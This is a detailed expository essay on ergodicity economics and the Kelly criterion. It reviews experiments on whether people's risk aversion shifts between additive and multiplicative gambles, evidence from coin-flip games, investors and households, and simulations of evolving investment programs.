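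The mathematics is therefore less arbitrary than it may look, but it does not give a reason to want growth, so Paul Samuelson's objection to Kelly betting still applies. Expected utility theory also does not depend on ergodicity, because it ranks gambles by the probability of each outcome and the value a person puts on it, without any assumption about averages over time. So ergodicity economics is a weak criticism of economists' mathematics, but it may still describe behaviour correctly, because people may pursue growth.

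In 2025 theorists extended the approach to games in which each player maximises their own growth rate. For example, suppose two people each decide whether to join a venture. If both join, each person's wealth rises by 50%, but if only one joins, that person loses 40% of their wealth. If each thinks the other will join half the time, joining is the same as betting all of one's wealth on Peters's coin. A player who maximises average wealth joins, but one who maximises growth joins only if the other's chance of joining is above 56%.

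### The prediction that separates the theories

*Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) points out that a growth maximiser can be thought of as an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function depends on the environment. To tell growth maximisers from people with log utility, an experimenter must therefore observe them in both additive and multiplicative environments. If relative risk aversion, γ, is a lasting trait, it should be the same in both, whereas a growth maximiser's γ should be 0 in the additive environment and 1 in the multiplicative one.

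The first experiment to test this used a fixed set of gains and losses, which Bonna lists in *Experiments in ergodicity*. We can combine them into two choices for a person with 1,000 Danish kroner. Each gamble has two equally likely results.

| Environment | Bolder gamble | More cautious gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Gain 428 or lose 321 | Gain 107 or lose 107 |
| Multiplicative | Wealth × 2.23 or × 0.45 | Wealth × 1.49 or × 0.82 |

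In both rows, the bolder gamble has the higher average and the more cautious one has the higher expected logarithm. An agent with γ = 0 takes the bolder gamble both times, and one with γ = 1 takes the more cautious gamble both times. A growth maximiser takes the bolder gamble in the additive environment and the more cautious one in the multiplicative environment.

But so is an agent whose γ is always 0.75. The additive gambles put less of the person's wealth at risk, so a moderately cautious agent can still choose the bolder one. A few switches like this therefore prove little. Experimenters need many different pairs of gambles to estimate the γ that best fits a person's choices in each environment.

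### The Copenhagen experiment

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, ran this test in Copenhagen. They recruited 20 people, excluding anyone with expertise in finance, mathematics, psychology or similar fields. They analysed data from 18, because one participant fell asleep and another failed to learn the task. Each participant made choices in a brain scanner on two days, one for each environment.

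Participants started each day with 1,000 kroner, about $155, then watched abstract images appear one at a time, each followed by a change in wealth. On the additive day, each image always added or removed the same sum. On the multiplicative day, which used a different set of images, each image multiplied wealth by a fixed factor, from a little under a half to a little over two. Participants saw each of the day's nine images 37 times. The instructions were the same on both days, and the experimenters didn't tell participants that the days differed.

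After this training, the participants made 312 choices between two gambles, each a pair of equally likely images. They did not see the results. At the end of the day, a computer picked ten of their chosen gambles at random and applied them to their wealth. They kept this wealth as real money, up to 2,000 kroner a day.

In 25 of the 312 choices, one gamble had the higher expected linear utility and the other had the higher expected log utility. Of these choices, participants picked the gamble with the higher expected log utility 72% of the time on the multiplicative day and 49% of the time on the additive day. The difference is in the predicted direction, but a growth maximiser should have avoided that gamble on the additive day, when participants were split almost evenly.

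Using all the choices, Meder and colleagues estimated the most likely γ as 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. The average increase was 1.00 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.17), compared with a predicted increase of 1. Every participant's pair of estimates was closer to the predicted pair, 0 and 1, than to any pair of equal values.

The researchers also compared three models of the choices. The growth-maximisation model centred γ on 0 for one day and 1 for the other, while a second model gave each person a single γ for both days. The third was prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses separately and usually weigh losses more heavily. Growth maximisation had a 97.6% probability of being the most common of the three among people like the participants. This is good evidence against fixed preferences but weaker evidence for growth maximisation, because neither rival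 model allowed a person's preferences to change between the days for some other reason.

### A larger replication

The experiment had only eighteen participants, and critics found that the two days differed in more than whether changes in wealth were additive or multiplicative. These critics included the economists Doctor, Wakker and Wang, in a 2020 letter, and Ford and Kay, in a 2022 paper. The outcomes may have been more ambiguous on one day than the other, and participants may have expected to reach different levels of wealth on the two days. The experimenters had also discarded training sequences that took wealth below zero or above 5,000 kroner. This removed mostly upward runs on the multiplicative day and mostly downward runs on the additive day, so participants saw a distorted sample of each environment.

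Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, including Peters, redesigned the experiment to remove these differences in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (2026). They preregistered their design and analysis, and planned to recruit between 50 and 150 participants, stopping once the evidence for or against a change in γ was strong. They stopped after recruiting 68 people and excluded ten, eight of them for doing poorly on easy test questions about the images.

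Participants now completed both environments in one visit, with a break of at least ten minutes between them. They could see their wealth throughout, and the training sequences were fully random. Each person made 160 choices in each environment and had 2.2 seconds for each choice. A coin toss settled each gamble immediately, and participants were paid real money in proportion to their final wealth in the game.

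| | Meder and colleagues | Skjold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 18 | 58 |
| Choices in each environment | 312 | 160 |
| Results visible | No | Yes |
| Gambles that counted | Ten a day | All |
| Estimated γ, additive | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Estimated γ, multiplicative | 1.15 | 1.06 |

The evidence that γ rises when stakes compound is now strong. The estimate rose for all 58 participants, and it rose in both halves of the choices. The result for all 58 is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical method pulls each person's estimate towards the average for that environment, which makes the shift look more uniform across people. But the shift also appears when the researchers estimate each person's γ separately.

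The evidence that γ takes the predicted values is less precise. The group's 95% interval for γ runs from −0.08 to 0.27 in the additive environment and from 0.66 to 1.46 in the multiplicative one. Both intervals include the predicted value, but the multiplicative one also includes values that imply quite different stakes. On the 60% coin, an agent with γ = 0.66 stakes about 30% of its wealth and one with γ = 1.46 about 14%, compared with the Kelly fraction of 20%.

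Skjold and colleagues tested two versions of the theory. The strict version requires risk aversion, γ, to be 0 when stakes add and 1 when they compound, while the weak version requires only that γ be higher when they compound. Each did far better than a fixed γ, but they were not tested against each other, so we can't tell whether the exact values add anything to the prediction that people become more cautious.

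People also differed in ways that growth maximisation does not explain. Those who were more cautious in one environment tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44. Skjold and colleagues conclude that lasting traits and the environment both affect behaviour, but that the environment mattered much more in their artificial setting.

### Learning a ranking

Participants could have produced the Copenhagen results by following a simple rule, without any concern for growth. Suppose a participant learns only the order of the nine images, from worst to best. She scores each image by its rank, from one point for the worst to nine for the best, then adds up the points in each gamble and picks the gamble with the higher total.

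In the first experiment, the additive images were evenly spaced in money, with 107 kroner between neighbours. The multiplicative images were evenly spaced in logarithms, with each factor about 1.22 times the one below. A gamble's total points therefore rank it by average gain on the additive day and by growth rate on the multiplicative day. In the additive example above, the bolder gamble scores 9 + 2 = 11 and the cautious one 6 + 4 = 10. In the multiplicative example, the bolder gamble scores 9 + 1 = 10 and the cautious one 7 + 4 = 11. If the participant used the same rule on both days, choosing the gamble with more points, she would look like a perfect growth maximiser, with γ = 0 on the additive day and γ = 1 on the multiplicative day.

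The images in the second experiment were less regular, but the rule would still come close. Each factor is between 1.11 and 1.37 times the one below, with no trend, while the differences between factors tend to increase towards the top. The test of whether participants had learned the images does not help either. Participants chose which of two images was better for their wealth, and Skjold and colleagues acknowledge that they could do this by knowing only the order. Skjold and colleagues checked some other simple habits, such as choosing the same side again after a win, and found that these did not explain the results.

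The ranking rule is only a possibility, and one result counts against both it and growth maximisation. On the additive day of the first experiment, a participant using either rule would have picked the gamble with the higher average on all 25 of the informative choices, but participants did so only about half the time. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could include one image that is far better than the rest. A growth maximiser would give it much more weight, while someone who only ranks images would still give it nine points.

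### The Brussels experiment

Showing people the numbers also rules out reliance on a learned ranking. Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, showed them online to economics students at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Each student made 40 choices in an additive setting and 40 in a multiplicative one. Five questions in each setting were easy, and the analysis included only the 81 of 100 students who answered enough of these correctly.

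In the other choices, both gambles had the same average result but one was riskier. For example, one gamble might raise wealth by 30% or cut it by 20%, while the other might raise it by 20% or cut it by 10%. Both gain 5% on average, but the first typically grows wealth by 2.0% a round and the second by 3.9%. A growth maximiser should always take the safer gamble in the multiplicative setting, but should be indifferent in the additive setting, where the two gambles are equally good for growth. The researchers could therefore study caution without choosing a utility function.

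Some of the students saw a clock that counted upwards beside each choice. It set no deadline, but these students finished the whole task faster, in a median of 579 seconds compared with 694 for the others. The two groups chose the safer gamble about equally often in the additive setting, but the students with a clock chose it more often in the multiplicative setting.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues take this as a sign that intuition favours growth and that deliberation, at least among economics students, favours the expected values they learn about in class. But the students who had no time limit are a problem for the theory, because they did not maximise growth even with the numbers in front of them. *The Brussels experiment* reports that they were close to indifferent between the gambles in the multiplicative setting, as people who maximise average wealth would be.

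The researchers also did not test whether the same students became more cautious when stakes compounded. They compared students with and without a clock within each setting, because they thought risk was hard to compare across settings. The reported probability of a chance result, 7 in 100,000, may be too small, since the calculation treats answers to different questions as independent even though the same students gave them.

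The students saw no results as they went along, and the incentives were also unusual. Only the six of the 81 students who finished with the most capital won money, which gave them all a reason to take more risk than if they had wanted steady growth.

### Utility of the final payment

Doctor, Wakker and Wang raised another objection to the first Copenhagen experiment. As Vanhoyweghen and colleagues report it, they argued that the analysis should have worked backwards from the end of the game, as Jan Mossin did for repeated bets, instead of applying a fixed utility function to each choice separately. A person with a fixed utility function may care about the final payment and plan for all the gambles still to come.

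Expected winnings from later gambles can make γ appear to change. Suppose a participant has log utility for the final payment, has 1,000 points now and expects later additive gambles to bring another 4,000. Winning or losing 300 points is a small change to an expected total of 5,000. An experimenter who compares it with the 1,000 points on the screen would estimate γ at about 0.2. In the multiplicative environment, an agent with log utility can consider one gamble at a time, so the same experimenter would estimate γ at 1. The participant's preferences have not changed, yet the estimates are close to those Peters predicts.

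The later gambles work like the bettor's inheritance in the earlier example. They matter less as the session goes on, so the planner's estimated γ in the additive environment should rise towards 1. Skjold and colleagues found a similar difference between environments in both halves of their sessions, which is some evidence against this explanation. Their design also kept in-game wealth within limits, so participants had less reason to expect large gains.

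Planning explains the first experiment even less well. Only ten gambles counted, and a person who always chose the option with the higher average payoff would expect about 500 kroner from the other nine. The estimated γ would then be about two-thirds, or higher once the risk in those gambles is included, but Meder and colleagues found 0.15. They also argue that participants could not have planned this way, because they would have had to remember earlier choices and work through a huge number of possible results.

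The limit on payments is a simpler reason for caution. In the first experiment, someone who always picked the faster-growing gamble on the multiplicative day would typically have almost tripled their 1,000 kroner over ten gambles, but the most they could be paid was 2,000. If participants knew this, even those who wanted only the highest average payment had a reason to avoid volatile gambles, because they could not keep anything above the limit. On the additive day, gains were smaller and the limit mattered less.

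Participants also had money outside the laboratory, which is a difficulty for both expected utility and growth maximisation. Someone with 20,000 kroner in savings and log utility for total wealth would choose almost as if γ were zero in both environments, because 1,000 kroner in the game is under 5% of their total. So would someone who wanted their total wealth to grow as fast as possible, since the game pays out once and the winnings then join their savings. The participants seem instead to have treated the money in the game as a separate fortune, and Meder and colleagues limit their claim to this money.

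### Ordinary gambles

Laboratory gambles usually pay fixed sums, and Skjold and colleagues note that most people are moderately cautious about them. If these gambles are additive, the theory predicts no caution. A growth maximiser in an additive environment should accept Collins's coin flip to win $50 or lose $40, and also to win $50,000 or lose $40,000, however little money they have.

Skjold and colleagues reply that a single gamble does not reveal how wealth will change afterwards, so the theory makes no definite prediction about that choice. But Meder and colleagues describe most laboratory studies as additive. If researchers can classify the environment after seeing people's choices, they can make the theory fit almost any amount of caution. The economist Alexis Akira Toda calls ergodicity economics pseudoscience because he thinks it has no implications that evidence could refute. That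 is too harsh on the Copenhagen experiments, where researchers fixed the environment in advance and predicted specific values of γ. His criticism is fairer when someone uses the theory to explain everyday caution, since few people know whether their gains will compound.

Even in additive environments, someone in real life who runs out of money must borrow, pay interest or default, so losses can affect later bets. Skjold and colleagues suggest that habits formed under such conditions may explain why participants in the additive game were slightly more cautious than the theory predicts.

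### How many gambles a test needs

If growth maximisers become richer than other people, an experimenter might try to recognise them by their wealth. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* uses simulated agents to test whether this can work in a reasonable time.

If bettors can only accept or refuse the whole bet on Peters's coin, a growth maximiser will refuse. After about 200 rounds, the growth maximiser has a 95% chance of being ahead of someone who accepts every time. If bettors can choose their stakes, a growth maximiser stakes 25% of their wealth and an agent with γ = 2 stakes about 12%. The growth maximiser then needs about 3,500 rounds to have a 95% chance of being ahead, far more than anyone would play in a laboratory.

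Researchers can answer this question sooner by studying people's choices, because a choice between two suitable gambles is informative whichever way the coin lands. But choices help only if the experimenter varies the environment, and the well-known experiment with a 60% coin kept it the same.

The simulation study also covers environments between additive and multiplicative, which would allow a harder test. If a gamble always changes the square root of wealth by a fixed amount, gains increase with wealth but less than proportionally, and a growth maximiser should behave as if γ were 0.5. Skjold and colleagues leave open whether people adapt to any environment other than the two they studied. A test of this would need to space the images unevenly, because otherwise a participant who had only learned to rank them would seem to have adapted perfectly.

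## Do gamblers and investors stake the Kelly fraction?

The well-known experiment with a 60% coin can still show whether people who know the odds stake anything like the Kelly fraction. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. The instructions stated in bold that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Players could bet any part of their money on heads or tails, had time for about 300 tosses, and took home their final balance, up to a maximum.

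A Kelly bettor would stake $5 on heads first, then $6 after a win or $4 after a loss. Very few people played like this.

| What players did | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|
| Finished with $200 or more | 21% |
| Finished with less than $2 | 28% |
| Staked everything on a single toss | 30% |
| Bet on tails at least once | 67% |
| Bet on tails more than five times | 48% |

Individual players swung between stakes that were too small and too large, although the average stake, 15% of the player's money, looks sensible. Such swings reduce growth. With this coin, someone who alternates between staking nothing and 30% also averages 15%, but gets only about two-fifths of the growth of someone who always stakes 15%. Betting on tails is worse, because a 15% stake on tails loses about as much growth as two 15% stakes on heads gain.

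Some players apparently doubted the coin, since a quarter of those who answered a question about it afterwards did not believe in the 60% bias. The 13 players who bet on tails more than a quarter of the time were more likely to do so just after a run of heads, as if tails were due, and doubt about the bias does not explain that timing. Quite a few players also thought it best to raise their stakes after losses, whereas a Kelly bettor lowers them, though Haghani and Dewey don't say how many. Others made small bets of a constant size. In interviews, players found the idea of betting a constant proportion of their money unintuitive. Their stakes were no better late in the session than early on.

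Only five of the 61 participants had heard of the Kelly criterion. One of these barely doubled his money and another had just broken even after about 100 tosses, so knowing of the rule did not guarantee good play.

A Kelly bettor's stake should also depend on the chance of winning. With $100 to bet at even money, he stakes $10 on a coin with a 55% chance of winning and $20 on one with a 60% chance. *Edge & Endowment Insensitivity in Bet Sizing* (Atanasov, Dana and colleagues, 2019) opens with these two coins and, as its title indicates, reports that bet sizes are insensitive to both the chance of winning and the money available.

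### The $250 cap

Haghani and Dewey capped winnings at $250 and told a player about the cap only when a bet could reach it. The cap makes the Kelly fraction a less suitable standard, because money above $250 is worth nothing to the player.

Suppose a player knows about the $250 limit and wants the highest average payout. With one toss left, the player should stake everything if they have less than $125, and just enough for a win to reach $250 if they have more. With two tosses left, one of the best plans is to bet the difference between the current sum and the nearest of $0, $125 and $250. These target amounts depend on the limit and the number of tosses left, but not on how strongly the coin favours heads. The same bets are therefore best for a 70% coin and a 60% coin, although the Kelly fraction is twice as large for the 70% coin.

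*Investing Lessons from Gambling on Coin Flips* (2016), a post on the personal finance blog Michael James on Money, works backwards in this way through 300 tosses. Any opening bet from $1.99 to $3.16, or 8% to 13% of the player's money, is equally good. The best play wins the full $250 more than 98% of the time. With only three tosses, the player should stake everything each time, and with 10,000 the best opening bet is at most 51 cents. *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game*, which solves the same problem separately, also gives an average payout of $246.61 for the best play over 300 tosses. The best play's advantage over Kelly betting is largest, at about $36, when the player has 23 tosses.

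The real players did not know the limit, so their best stakes depended on their guess about it. Anyone who expected a modest limit had a good reason to stake less than 20%, so the low average stake is weak evidence against Kelly betting. But the limit gave players no reason to bet on tails or to stake erratically. Haghani and Dewey calculated that a player who staked any constant share from 10% to 20% on heads would have reached $250 about 95% of the time, but the real players took home $91 on average.

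### Savings outside the game

Players also had money elsewhere, which works like the bettor's inheritance in the earlier example. Viswanathan (2016), in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*, shows how large the best stake can then be for someone with log utility. If a player has g dollars in the game and w dollars outside it, and one toss remains, the best stake as a share of the game money is

(2p − 1)(1 + w/g),

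or everything if the formula gives more than 100%. With $25 in the game and $1,000 in savings, it gives 820%, so the player should stake it all.

A player has more reason to be careful in a longer game, because losing the $25 also means losing the chance to make any later bets. With 25 tosses to come and savings a thousand times the game money, Viswanathan finds a best first stake of about 66%. With 300 tosses, no limit on winnings and $1,000 in savings, his method gives about 23%, close to the Kelly fraction. The savings matter little here because 300 Kelly bets would typically turn $25 into about $10,500. Outside wealth can therefore explain why someone would stake everything on heads near the end, but not early on, and it never justifies a bet on tails.

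### Gamblers who know the rule

Some professionals do bet by the Kelly criterion. Edward Thorp used it, as did Bill Benter when betting on horse races in Hong Kong. Both usually staked less than the full Kelly fraction. The bond investor Bill Gross learned the method from Thorp's book *Beat the Dealer*. Ziemba (2013) recounts in *Response to Paul A Samuelson letters and papers* that Gross read the book in 1966, went to Las Vegas and turned $200 into $10,000 over a summer. Gross later said of his firm, which managed almost $1 trillion, that "professional blackjack is being played in this trading room".

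These men were following advice, so their success is not evidence of whether Kelly betting emerges without it. Bettors who have not had the advice are becoming harder to find. Whelan notes that many websites now offer "Kelly calculators" to sports bettors, a group that could grow in the United States once the federal ban on sports betting ended in 2018. Even so, Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues (2021) say in *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* that people without a deeper understanding of the problem often fall back on flat betting, which does not adjust the stake to the odds.

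Professionals who use the Kelly rule have a practical reason to stake less than it calls for. Their probabilities are estimates, and an error can make the Kelly stake too large, as in an example from Uhrín and colleagues. A coin lands tails 40% of the time, but a bettor thinks the chance is 45% and a bookmaker thinks it is 35%. After taking a margin, the bookmaker pays $1.71 in profit per dollar staked on tails. The bettor is right that tails is a good bet, but his estimate gives a Kelly fraction of 12.9%, while the true chance gives only 5%. If he stakes 12.9%, his wealth shrinks by about 0.3% a bet, whereas if he stakes half as much, it grows by about 0.2%. When Uhrín and colleagues tested strategies on horse racing, basketball and football, a version of fractional Kelly that adapts to results did well in most settings.

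For ordinary gamblers, the Kelly fraction is usually zero. Casino games favour the house, and Whelan puts the bookmaker's margin in competitive sports betting at around 4%, so a bettor has an edge only with better information than the bookmaker. Millions of people bet without that information, but they might still be staking the Kelly fraction implied by their own mistaken beliefs, since many overrate their chances. In *It's a Sure Win!*, Chegere, Falco and colleagues offered regular sports bettors in Tanzania a sports bet and a draw from an urn with identical odds. The bettors valued the sports bet more highly and were more optimistic about winning it, though they were no more likely to win. This optimism explains why they bet, but it does not show that they size their bets to maximise growth.

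### Buffett and Soros

Ziemba claims that Warren Buffett and George Soros "behave as if they were full Kelly bettors". Nobody has shown that either man calculated Kelly fractions, so if Ziemba is right, they may have arrived at the rule through their own judgement.

He infers this from how they invest and what happened to their money. A Kelly bettor typically puts large sums into a few of the best opportunities, diversifies little, has many losing months, and usually ends up very rich. Buffett and Soros fit this description. Ziemba and MacLean list the two investors' largest shareholdings in September 2008, when Soros's fund had just over half of its share portfolio in the Brazilian oil company Petrobras.

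But large positions do not show that an investor is maximising growth. Suppose a share's price has a standard deviation of 40% a year. Putting half of one's wealth into it is the Kelly bet for someone who expects it to return 8% a year more than a safe investment. It is also the right bet for someone with γ = 2 who expects 16% more, and it is twice the Kelly bet if the true figure is 4%. A list of shareholdings also leaves out cash, currency positions and hedges, so it does not show what fraction of the fund's wealth was at risk.

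We can make a rough test from the returns themselves. Let an investment return m more than a safe one on average, with standard deviation s. If an investor keeps a share f of wealth in it and its price moves in small steps, wealth grows at about

safe rate + fm − f²s²/2.

This is highest at f = m/s², which is the Kelly fraction. An investor with power utility holds about 1/γ times as much. It follows that for the investor's whole portfolio, with average excess return M and standard deviation S,

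γ = M/S².

Andrea Frazzini, David Kabiller and Lasse Pedersen, in *Buffett's Alpha* (2018), found that Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway returned 18.6% a year more than Treasury bills over four decades, with a standard deviation of 23.5%. This gives a γ of about 3.4, which on the face of it suggests that Berkshire was close to one-third Kelly, taking slightly less than a third of the risk that would have maximised growth. A full Kelly bettor with the same standard deviation would have expected an excess return of only 5.5% a year, so Buffett would have had to be lucky by another 13 points a year. He might also have wanted to take more risk but been unwilling or unable to borrow enough.

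Ziemba and MacLean also repeat an estimate that John Maynard Keynes, who ran the endowment of King's College, Cambridge, from 1927 to 1945, was an 80% Kelly bettor, which corresponds to γ = 1.25. Eighteen years of returns are too few to support such a precise figure. If the endowment's returns had a standard deviation of 25% a year, the 95% margin of error would be almost 12 percentage points on its average return and about 1.9 on γ.

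The larger problem is that Ziemba chose investors who had already become very rich. Suppose equal numbers of gamblers stake 10%, 20% and 40% of their money on each of 100 tosses of their own 60% coins. About 4% of those who stake 40% multiply their money at least a thousandfold, compared with 0.5% of those who stake 20%, the Kelly fraction, and almost none of those who stake 10%. So about nine in ten of these big winners staked twice the Kelly fraction, although the typical gambler who does this loses money. Anyone who studied only the big winners would wrongly conclude that overbetting is the best strategy. A fair test would choose investors before their results were known and also follow those who failed.

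Knowing what the investors believed would also help, and Ziemba and MacLean describe one case where they have some idea. The fund manager Mohnish Pabrai thought an investment had an 80% chance of at least doubling, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. If it exactly doubled in the good case, the Kelly fraction would be 97.5%, but Pabrai invested 10%. Taken alone, this choice implies a γ of about 22. Ziemba and MacLean reasonably point out that he had other opportunities and might have misjudged the probabilities, but such allowances could reconcile almost any stake with almost any attitude to risk.

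### Estimates of γ for ordinary people

Economists have estimated γ for ordinary people from several kinds of behaviour, including how much of their wealth they hold in shares, which gives γ through the formula above. Haghani and Dewey give the average real return on American shares over 50 years as a little over 5% a year, with a standard deviation of about 15%. If safe savings earn nothing after inflation, the Kelly fraction is 0.05/0.15², or 222%, so a log investor would borrow more than their own wealth to buy shares. Someone with 60% of their wealth in shares has a γ of 3.7. No value of γ can explain why many households own no shares, unless buying them has some further drawback.

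Insurance choices imply much higher values of γ. Justin Sydnor's *(Over)insuring Modest Risks* (2010) found that many American homeowners paid about $100 a year to lower their deductible from $1,000 to $500. Fewer than one in twenty made a claim each year, so the lower deductible was worth less than $25 a year on average. For a household with $100,000, this choice implies a γ of more than 200. Someone that cautious would stake about 0.1% of their wealth on the 60% coin. Few economists believe that people are this averse to risk in general. A more likely explanation is that homeowners dislike the loss itself and do not weigh it against their total wealth.

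Estimates of γ based on working hours are lower. A higher wage gives people a reason to work longer, because each hour earns more, but it also makes them richer, so they have less need of an extra dollar. With log utility (γ = 1) and no other income, the two effects cancel and hours stay the same. With a higher γ, people work less as wages rise. Raj Chetty, in *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (2006), used 33 studies of labour supply to estimate an average γ of about 1. For γ to exceed 2, people would have to cut their hours more sharply when wages rise than any of those studies had found.

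In *The Marginal Utility of Income* (2008), Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell estimated γ from surveys of happiness in more than 50 countries. γ is 1 if each doubling of income adds the same amount of happiness. Their estimates from six surveys ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, which means that happiness rises slightly more slowly than the logarithm of income. They had to assume that equal steps on the scale people used to report their happiness reflect equal differences in utility.

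In *Relative Risk Aversion* (2022), Ali Elminejad, Tomas Havranek and Zuzana Irsova collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies of how people's spending moves with the returns on their investments. After correcting for researchers' tendency to publish larger estimates more readily, they found an average of about 1 in economics settings and between 2 and 7 in finance settings.

| Evidence | γ | Stake on the 60% coin |
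|---|---|---|
| Working hours | About 1 | 20% |
| Reported happiness | 1.2 to 1.3 | 15% to 17% |
| Spending and returns, economics settings | About 1 | 20% |
| Spending and returns, finance settings | 2 to 7 | 3% to 10% |
| Home insurance | Over 200 | 0.1% |

The γ values near 1 give some support to Bernoulli's idea that people value money roughly by its logarithm. They give much weaker support to the idea that people stake the Kelly fraction, because choosing working hours or answering a survey involves no bet. The evidence closest to betting comes from finance, where γ is usually higher. Paul Samuelson thought γ = 2, roughly half Kelly, fitted the data well, and Whelan says most people probably do not have log utility.

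One γ may not describe a person in every setting. Skjold and colleagues found that it rose to about 1 when stakes compounded, but the values in the table vary even more across real decisions. That variation does not match the split between compounding and non-compounding stakes, since saving compounds for most households and still tends to give values above 1.

### Households that become richer

Under power utility, a household also keeps the same share of its wealth in risky assets as it becomes richer, if its investment opportunities and other income do not change. Surveys taken at a single date usually show that richer households hold a larger share in risky assets. But this may only be because people who tolerate more risk are more likely to have become rich, so researchers have followed the same households over time.

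*Do Wealth Fluctuations Generate Time-Varying Risk Aversion?* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2008) found that changes in an American household's wealth had almost no effect on the share of liquid assets it kept in risky investments. *Relative Risk Aversion Is Constant* (Chiappori and Paiella, 2011) reached a similar conclusion about Italian households. But *Twin Picks* (Calvet and Sodini, 2014) compared Swedish twins and found that the richer twin tended to hold a larger share in risky assets, as we would expect if people become less averse to proportional risks as they grow richer.

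Inertia makes it harder to compare households' investments with the Kelly fraction. Brunnermeier and Nagel found that households are slow to rebalance after their investments rise or fall. Suppose a household has $50,000 in stocks and $50,000 in cash, and the stocks double in value. If it does nothing, the fraction of its wealth in stocks rises from 50% to 67% without any change in its attitude to risk. If it then saves another $50,000 in cash, the fraction returns to 50%, again without any decision about risk.

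Even perfectly constant shares would not single out Kelly bettors, any more than a steady 10% stake on the coin does.

### The Kelly fraction of a real investor

To test whether someone stakes the Kelly fraction, we need to know what that fraction is, and for most investors we do not. The first difficulty is deciding what counts as wealth. A 30-year-old might have $50,000 in savings, all in shares, and secure future wages worth $950,000 today. Her γ is 2.2 if we count only her savings, but 44 if we include her future wages, because shares are then only 5% of her wealth. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with Viswanathan's players.

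The need to cover future spending has the opposite effect. Suppose a retired man has $500,000 but must keep $400,000 safe to cover his basic living costs. If he has log utility over the remaining $100,000, he puts 222% of it, or $222,000, into shares. That is 44% of all his money, so he appears to have a γ of 5.

Fees can change the Kelly fraction just as much. A charge of 1.5% a year on shares lowers their excess return from 5% to 3.5% and the Kelly fraction from 222% to 156%. At the racetrack, fees can determine whether any bet is worthwhile. Ziemba and MacLean describe a betting system that started with $5,000 and placed $1.5 million of bets in 2004. It lost 7% of the money staked, but the bettors received rebates averaging 9%, so they made about $30,000. An observer who did not know about the rebates would have thought the correct stake was zero.

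Estimating the probabilities is often the hardest part of calculating the Kelly fraction. If a loss of any size is possible, even a tiny stake could ruin the investor, so the Kelly fraction is zero. But any set of past returns has a worst case, so the same calculation on past data gives a positive stake. *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative* (Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner, 2017) identifies many cases in which the stake calculated from data is much larger than the stake calculated from the true distribution.

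For shares, the main uncertainty is the average return. Fifty years of returns with a standard deviation of 15% give an average of 5% a 95% margin of error of about 4.2 percentage points, so the Kelly fraction could be from 37% to 407%. Someone with 60% of total wealth in shares has a γ of 3.7 if she expects them to return 5% a year more than safe savings. If she expects only 1.35% more, she is staking exactly the Kelly fraction. Both beliefs are consistent with fifty years of data.

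## Does trial-and-error learning arrive at Kelly betting?

An investor who cannot calculate the Kelly fraction might still find it by trying different stakes and keeping those that work. Haghani and Dewey's players did not manage this in half an hour, but 300 tosses are very few for this. A player of the 60% coin could stake 10% of current wealth on some tosses and 20% on others, then compare the average change in the logarithm of wealth. The player would need about 5,100 tosses at each stake to have a 95% chance of finding that 20% did better. A player who also works out what the other stake would have earned on every toss needs only about 1,050 tosses in all, because both stakes are then compared on the same tosses.

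The player must also judge stakes by the right measure, because someone who compares average percentage gains will keep raising the stake until the whole bankroll is at risk.

A third way to learn is to copy whoever is richer. The result depends on how many tosses people bet on before they compare wealth. After one toss, someone who stakes 40% has a 60% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes 20%. The chance falls to 38% after ten tosses of the same coin and to 13% after 100. Copying the winner leads to ever larger stakes if everyone starts afresh with equal wealth before each toss, but it leads towards the Kelly fraction if people compare fortunes built up over many tosses.

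### Breeding investment programs

Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé (2007), in *On the Evolution of Investment Strategies and the Kelly Rule*, let wealth accumulate in this way. They used genetic programming, in which a computer copies, alters and recombines short programs and keeps those that score well. According to Evstigneev and colleagues, the simulated market had 2,000 programs of up to 128 lines each. Each program's only task was to divide its wealth among the available assets.

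One version had three assets and three states of the world, and each asset paid out in only one state. State 1 was followed by state 1 with probability 70%, state 2 with 20% and state 3 with 10%, so in state 1 the generalised Kelly rule divides wealth 70:20:10 among the assets. The programs received the current state as input, but not the probabilities or the rule, and the first programs did not follow the rule.

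In each round, the computer held 20 small tournaments. For each one, it picked four programs at random, ranked them by wealth and replaced the two poorest with copies of the two richest. It then changed some of the copies' instructions at random, swapped others between programs and sometimes inserted new code. Each copy started with the money of the program it replaced, not the winner's, or with 1% of all wealth if the replaced program had nothing.

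Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé found that over 250,000 rounds, both the market's prices and the richest program's portfolio converged to the Kelly rule. This happened whether or not the assets allowed programs to insure every risk, and whether or not each state depended on the previous one.

Most of the improvement came early, and nearly perfect matches to the Kelly rule took much longer to appear, because large mistakes lose far more wealth than small ones. Once prices match the rule, a program that divides its wealth equally among the three assets typically loses about 26% of its wealth share in a round, while one that divides it 68:22:10 in state 1 loses only about 0.1%.

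When programs could also see the last prices for the current state, prices still converged to the Kelly rule, though less smoothly. But almost all the successful programs spent some of their time holding the market portfolio, in which every asset is held in proportion to its price. This protected them from heavy losses, as it did the most cautious trader in the coin market.

Evstigneev and colleagues examined the richest program at the end of one such run. In state 3, it held the market portfolio if the first asset was cheap or the second was already at its Kelly price. Otherwise it put between 8% and 11% of its wealth into the second asset, compared with the Kelly share of 10%, and divided the rest between the other two in proportion to their prices. Other programs specialised in other assets and states. Prices can therefore reach their Kelly values even if the richest investor applies the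 Kelly rule to only one asset at a time.

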